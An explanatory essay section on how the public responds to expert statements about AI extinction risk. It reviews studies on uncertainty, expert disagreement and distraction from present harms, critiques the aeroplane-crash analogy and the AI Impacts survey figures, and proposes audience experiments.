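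Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, studied predictions, which are closer to the AI case. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They didn't dislike advisers who gave a probability or a range, and when they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. This suggests that people would respond better to Hinton's "10% chance" than to his "nobody knows", even though the second remark helps them judge how much to rely on the first.

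A speaker's apparent motives also affect trust. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) found that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones, because readers could see that he was arguing against his own interests. Warnings from AI companies are harder to interpret. A researcher who says that his employer's product might kill everyone seems to be arguing against his interests, but a cynic will reply that the warning advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon insisted that it was "not a marketing stunt". In the interview series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her, since an AI lab pays her. The public seems divided, as about half of the respondents to Politico's September poll thought that the AI leaders issuing warnings believed what they were saying.

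### When experts contradict each other

Audiences seem to respond worse to disagreement between experts than to uncertainty the experts share. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that showing audiences disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, for instance on trust, while giving them error ranges or probabilities tended to have positive effects or none. This suggests why hearing experts contradict each other about AI might leave people less willing to believe any of them.

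There is also evidence that disagreement makes people more alarmed. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting estimates of an environmental risk and reported in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997) that they put too much weight on the higher one. If people treat estimates of AI risk the same way, Irving's 50% will affect them more than a sceptic's low figure, even if they trust both speakers equally.

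How listeners combine two probabilities can affect their conclusion more than either speaker's reasons do. If we ignore the difference in time span, the plain average of Irving's 50% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 6%. Someone who believes the more frightening expert ends up at 50%, and someone who decides that experts know nothing may return to their earlier view.

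Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only the number in a message about AI risk. The AI message tests described earlier compared whole articles, videos or themes, so they can't show whether "a 10% chance" moves people more than "a 1% chance" or "a real chance". Researchers could test this cheaply by giving randomly chosen groups the same short statement from the same scientist, with the chance given as 1%, 10%, 50% or in words only, and then asking how much people trusted the scientist and what they wanted governments to do. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, the number should make little difference as long as it isn't close to zero. Asking people for their own percentage would be less useful, because many would repeat the one they had just read.

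### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Wachter's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from real issues is partly a testable claim about audiences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits.

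Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about these present harms than about extinction.

The experiments measured concern just after people had read some headlines, when they could worry about one more thing without worrying less about others. Parliaments have limited time for AI bills and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, even if it doesn't do so in readers' minds. The experiments also didn't vary the likelihood of catastrophe stated in the headlines, so they can't show whether a figure such as 50% would have a different effect.

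### Would you board the plane?

Speakers often explain a 10% risk by comparing it to a flight. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They then wrote that half of the more than 700 researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

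Their evidence was weaker than it sounded. The result came from only 162 people, who had answered a question about human inability to control AI. Another 149 had answered the general question, and their median answer was 5%. The 2024 survey supports the claim better, since 51% of its 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Comparing the risk to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing shows clearly what 10% means. Many people hear "10%" as "probably fine", which is reasonable for a chance of rain. Commercial flights killed about one passenger per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, according to an estimate by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing would be more than a million times as dangerous as an ordinary flight. The comparison also shows that a risk can be unacceptable even when the bad outcome is unlikely.

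The plane comparison works less well as a guide to what anyone should do about AI. A passenger can decline to board, but nobody can opt out of human extinction, and a person who refuses to use AI faces the same danger as everyone else. The real situation is worse because other people are imposing the risk. Instead of "Would you board?", it would be closer to ask passengers already in their seats whether the airline should be allowed to take off.

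The benefits differ too. A traveller who refuses a dangerous plane can take another and lose only an afternoon. People who want fast AI progress think delay would cause deaths, for example because cures would arrive later. For them, a medical evacuation is a better comparison. A patient with a 30% chance of dying if left on the ground should accept a flight with a 10% chance of crashing, if the hospital can save them. But that patient is risking only their own life. The same person might refuse a 10% chance of killing everyone, including people who aren't ill and people not yet born, however good the hospital was.

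When aircraft engineers give a probability, listeners assume that it comes from tested parts and past accidents. Comparing AI researchers to these engineers lends the researchers some of the same authority, though they have neither kind of evidence. Critics are right to object to this, but their objection is less reassuring than they might hope. If the engineers admitted that they were guessing, and that their guesses ranged from 0% to 70%, most travellers would still refuse to board. They would want an inspection, and with a plane they could wait on the ground until it was done.

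Nobody appears to have tested how the comparison affects an audience. A researcher could explain a 10% risk to one group with the ordinary flight, to a second with the medical evacuation and to a third with no comparison, and ask all three whether AI development should continue. If the first two groups gave very different answers, speakers would be persuading people with their choice of comparison as well as with the number.
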